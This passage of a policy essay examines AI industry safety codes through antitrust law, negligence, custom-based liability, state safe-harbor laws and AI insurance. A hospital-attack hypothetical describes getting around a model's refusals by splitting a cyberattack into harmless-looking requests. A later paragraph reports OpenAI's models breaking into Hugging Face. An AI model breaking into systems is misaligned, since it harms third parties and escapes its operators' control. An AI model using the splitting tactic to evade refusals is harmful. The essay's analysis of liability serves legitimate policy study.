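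A joint text on how to report test results should raise few problems, since it gives customers more information and leaves each company free to sell what it likes. Common minimum safeguards are probably defensible too, if the companies can show that the safeguards work and that smaller rivals can afford them. An agreement among developers not to release a model for six months is much riskier because it directly limits what customers can buy, though any one developer may decide on its own to wait that long.

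Officials' approval also gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to keep prices up. The Court answered that officials' tacit approval could not make a scheme lawful, because only Congress can grant an exemption. The present Justice Department is unlikely to sue over an accord that the president signed, but a state or an injured competitor could, and a successful private plaintiff can normally collect three times its losses.

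Courts pay particular attention to private standards that governments adopt. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private electrical code that many states and cities routinely made law. Steel companies feared a proposal to allow plastic conduit for wiring, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable, even though they were influencing a text that legislatures would use. If SB 53 or an Illinois audit makes an industry text important, a developer runs the same risk if it fills the drafting committee with supporters to keep out a rival's safer method. Congress has limited damages against standards organisations that register their work with the government, but not against the companies that take part.

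The European Commission has used competition law against the opposite kind of agreement, in which companies promise each other not to exceed a minimum. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. All three could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, and they had assured each other that none would. Six AI companies that settle on "minimum internal standards" in January should therefore leave each other free to do more.

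These rules also apply to evaluators. A joint refusal to sign contracts with a publication veto would give them bargaining power because they would be acting together. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists lost after jointly refusing to send insurers the X-rays they wanted for checking claims, though the dentists said they were protecting patients. The evaluators' case is better because they want to publish information, whereas the dentists withheld it from their customers. Evaluators would still be safer with a code that explains why a veto makes an assessment untrustworthy and leaves each organisation to decide which contracts it signs. The filmmakers' statement took this approach and never asked directors to promise not to pay for clips.

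## Whether following a code protects an AI developer from liability

A developer can follow a safety code exactly and still release a model that somebody uses to hurt people. An injured person who sues in an American court will usually claim negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Judges in negligence cases regularly hear evidence about the normal practice of the defendant's trade. A safety code is therefore more likely to influence the result than a fair use code is, since judges have decided fair use cases without relying on what filmmakers normally do.

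The injured person has to prove four things:

1. The defendant had a duty to take care not to cause this kind of harm to people like the plaintiff.
2. The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
3. The breach caused the harm, and the connection is not too remote.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates.

Custom mainly affects the second step. Whether a developer followed it is evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care, but this evidence is usually not conclusive.

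### Two tugs without working radios

The leading case on custom, reprinted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* (1932), concerns coal barges lost in a storm. The tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York. Around midnight on 8 March 1928, they passed the Delaware Breakwater without taking shelter there because the weather was fair. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow eventually sank off New Jersey.

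A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts at ten every morning and evening. Four other tows had sheltered at the Breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard neither forecast because their radios were out of order. The radios belonged to the masters and were "partly a toy", and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

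In 1932, Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that a tug owner's failure to provide radios was not sufficiently defended by the fact that only one company on the coast had equipped its tugs with them. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug with half a mile of barges behind it could not easily get out of trouble. Hand accepted that common practice is reasonable in most cases, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

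Lawyers remember the case for those lines, but Hand did not need to overrule a settled custom, because he found that "there was no custom at all as to receiving sets". Some tugs had them and others did not. When practice is divided, he wrote, a court can conclude that the careful companies were right. A single cautious competitor can therefore make the rest of a trade look careless.

The cargo owners also had unusually good evidence of causation. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the evening one. The barges' owner shared the liability because the barges leaked and their pumps failed.

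Later courts have cited the case hundreds of times. One federal appeals court repeated that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" of negligence. Another warned in 1996 against finding, without good reason, that a whole trade had lagged. Someone who challenges an industry's code therefore needs to identify a precaution that the code should have included.

### Why doctors get more deference

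Custom has traditionally carried more weight in medicine. In many American states, a doctor who gave the treatment competent doctors customarily give has met the legal standard, and a patient normally needs another doctor to testify that the treatment fell short. Judges and juries can more easily see why a tug should have a radio than decide which operation a surgeon should have chosen.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the best-known exception. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had it. Washington's supreme court held two doctors negligent for following that practice, since the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved a young woman's sight. The next year, the state legislature passed a statute to restore the profession's standard.

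Courts are more likely to treat an AI developers' code like the tug owners' practice than like medical custom, although developers could argue that their work is also too technical for a jury. States license doctors and can stop them from practising, but nobody licenses AI developers. Medical customs also grow out of treating patients who chose to see a doctor, whereas the people injured by an AI model may never have used one.

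### A hospital patient sues

In a hypothetical case, an industry code requires developers to test a new model by making 500 attempts to get its help with a cyberattack, each in a single request. A developer makes all 500, and the model refuses nearly every time. After release, a criminal gets around the refusals by splitting an attack into dozens of harmless-looking requests, and shuts down a hospital's computers. Surgeons have to postpone an urgent operation, and the delay leaves the patient permanently disabled. The patient, who has never used the model, sues the developer.

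The developer argues that it had no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. Courts are often reluctant to impose such a duty, but less so when the defendant's own conduct created a foreseeable danger. The code helps the patient here because the developer would not have tested for cyberattacks if it had thought them unlikely.

**Breach.** The developer argues that the code reflects the considered view of the people who know most about these models, and shows that it met every requirement. The patient answers that one rival also tests long conversations, which the code does not require, just as one company in *The T.J. Hooper* had equipped its tugs with radios. If developers alone wrote the code, she will add that they had an interest in keeping compliance cheap.

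Both sides can use a formula that Hand proposed in 1947, in another case about a barge. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose that testing long conversations costs $300,000 and would have cut the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%, and that the attack caused $40 million of harm. The test would have prevented an expected loss of

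(3% − 1%) × $40 million = $800,000.

That is more than the test cost, so leaving it out was careless even though the code did not require it. The developer might reply that the test would also have delayed the release by two weeks and lost the company $5 million in sales, which would reverse the result. The patient would dispute whether those sales were lost or only postponed. Neither side is likely to have a good estimate of the probabilities, so a judge or jury may give the code more weight.

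Even a careless omission makes the developer liable only if it caused the injury. The patient has to show that the longer test would have exposed the weakness, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the criminal could not have used another model instead. She has no witness like the master of the *Montrose*, and may need the developer's internal records to prove this.

Her disability clearly counts as harm. A supplier that only lost sales while the hospital was closed would find it harder to claim, because negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses.

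If the developer had announced that it followed the code but made only 200 of the 500 attempts, the plaintiff's lawyers would show the jury that the company had recognised a precaution and skipped it. Many courts admit a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care without treating every violation as negligence, since companies would otherwise have a reason to write weak rules or none. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing 300 attempts mattered. In the copy-shop litigation, Kinko's staff handbook similarly hurt the company by showing what it knew.

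The false announcement creates a separate problem for the developer. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023) describes existing consumer-protection law and the courts as a backstop when developers break promises about safety. A public authority could act against a deceptive claim before anyone was hurt. Consumer-protection law would help the patient less, because she never relied on the announcement.

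Following a code protects a developer much less against claims that don't depend on carelessness. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software and AI systems as products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but the developer can be liable even if it took every customary precaution.

### Statutes that reward following a framework

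A legislature can give a code more force than Hand's rule allows. Ohio did this for data security in 2018. A business accused in a lawsuit of causing a breach of personal data through poor security can defend itself by showing that it wrote, maintained and followed a security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The statute names several frameworks, including one from NIST, and businesses normally have a year to catch up when one changes. Judges still have to decide whether the programme reasonably conformed, but they compare it with a published text instead of asking what a careful business would have done.

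NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the framework's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so this defence would not stop the hospital patient's negligence claim.

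Colorado has abandoned a similar approach. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and offered a defence to those that followed NIST's framework and corrected their violations. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care, the required risk-management programmes and the defences. The new law focuses on notifying people and giving them human review.

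The law firm thinks the loss of the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. This is persuasive, since a company needs a framework to explain what "reasonable care" means but can check for itself whether it sent a notice. Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that complying with the new law is no defence to claims under other laws.

Some newer proposals would reward a company for passing an outside check. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends independent verification organisations, private bodies that would hold a government licence to test AI systems against safety standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the study and so had an interest in what it recommended.

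Connecticut enacted a voluntary version in June 2026. From July 2027, the state may license up to five such organisations. The state will set the outcomes they must achieve, and the organisations will write the technical criteria. A successful verification will count as evidence in a civil lawsuit.

A bill in Ohio would go much further. Courts would presume that a verified company is not liable for the type of harm the verifier checked. An injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026. Under it, the patient in the hospital attack would probably lose even if she proved that a cheap extra test would have prevented the attack. The tug owners would have won under such a rule if a licensed verifier had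 approved tugs without radios.

Gabriel Weil, a critic of the model, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio texts bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier that wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. The more a certificate protects developers from injured people's claims, the more that leniency could harm those people.

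### What insurers are doing

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common, so many cover losses from it without mentioning it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

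More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April 2026, according to reporting cited by CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose coverage because the opposing lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using exclusions until businesses renewed their policies. By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Film insurers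 had extended errors and omissions cover to fair use in 2007.

Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover:

- Munich Re pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla covers errors and some regulatory violations, up to $25 million for each customer.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but requires certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter.

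AIUC's arrangement is the closest to what happened in film. Its standard serves the same purpose as the filmmakers' statement, and the outside tests serve the same purpose as the lawyer's opinion letter. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, also describes insurers examining customers' AI systems before agreeing to cover them. In its survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, so insurers have customers to gain, as they did among documentary makers.

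The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a specialist market would develop. That may well be right for an ordinary business using a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a frontier developer. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of perhaps $300 million for emerging AI risks, far less than it might have to pay. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance also did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

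### Could they do what film insurers did?

Insurers have shaped safety practice before. LawAI describes how they encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, paid for standards for electrical equipment, and later funded crash ratings for cars. Cyber insurance is a more recent but disputed precedent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making it normal to require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the market for lessons about AI, found that insurers mostly competed on price, checked security superficially, and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

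Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can easily ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but will find it much harder to judge how well the company protects its whole network. Film insurers had an easier job than cyber or AI insurers, because a lawyer could watch the finished film and the film would not change afterwards. A developer can update an AI model the week after an insurer approves it, and customers can connect it to tools that nobody tested.

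Insurers also have less power over frontier developers than they had over filmmakers. Broadcasters would not air a documentary without insurance, but developers can release models directly to the public. OpenAI has kept releasing models with cover far below its possible liabilities. Insurers have more influence over businesses that use the models, because those businesses' customers often demand proof of insurance. A company selling an AI agent to hospitals may therefore have to meet AIUC-1 or a similar standard, while the developer of the underlying model does not.

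The law could change this by requiring developers to have insurance before they release a model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required for nuclear power. Insurers would then become gatekeepers for frontier models too, if they were willing to write the policies.

AI may be harder to insure than documentary films, because a fault in one model can injure many customers at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year, it should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, about ten businesses will claim in a typical year, and more than twenty almost never will. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one fault hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same,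 but a $10 billion loss could easily bankrupt the insurer. Film insurers did not have this problem, because a lawsuit over one documentary's clips did not lead to lawsuits over many others.

### People who had no part in the code

When a documentary maker wrongly relies on fair use, the copyright owner usually loses a licence fee, which a court can later order the filmmaker to pay. A payment cannot restore the hospital patient's health, and she never had a chance to object to the 500-attempt rule. Together, these points are a much stronger objection to a self-written code than the complaint that record companies were not included when filmmakers wrote theirs.

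Even Epstein would not let a custom bind strangers like the patient. But he defended the 1976 Classroom Guidelines, arguing that universities outside the talks could safely rely on a deal made by others with a large enough stake to bargain carefully. If only developers write the code, the patient has no such representative. Developers would have to spend money or time on every extra test, while much of the benefit would go to people they will never meet.

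Developers can be harmed by each other's mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, and asked it for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study. A well-known company can at least make such demands in public, but most injured third parties could not do so effectively.

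Contracts widen the difference between a developer's liability to customers and its liability to strangers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit most of what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. The patient never agreed to those terms, so they don't limit her claim. But she can collect only what the developer and its insurers can pay. If a model caused $500 billion of harm and they could pay only $50 billion, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the developer would have had too little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

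Nuclear law offers a partial remedy. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator carries private insurance, and the industry contributes to a second layer of compensation after a serious accident. A July 2026 report by 37 authors, from AIUC, other insurance firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, sketches a similar scheme for AI. About $500 million of private cover would come first, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and the government would back both. Developers who had to pay for each other's disasters would have a direct reason to object to a weak code. The fund would be more than enough to compensate the hospital patient, but it would cover less than a tenth of a $500 billion loss.
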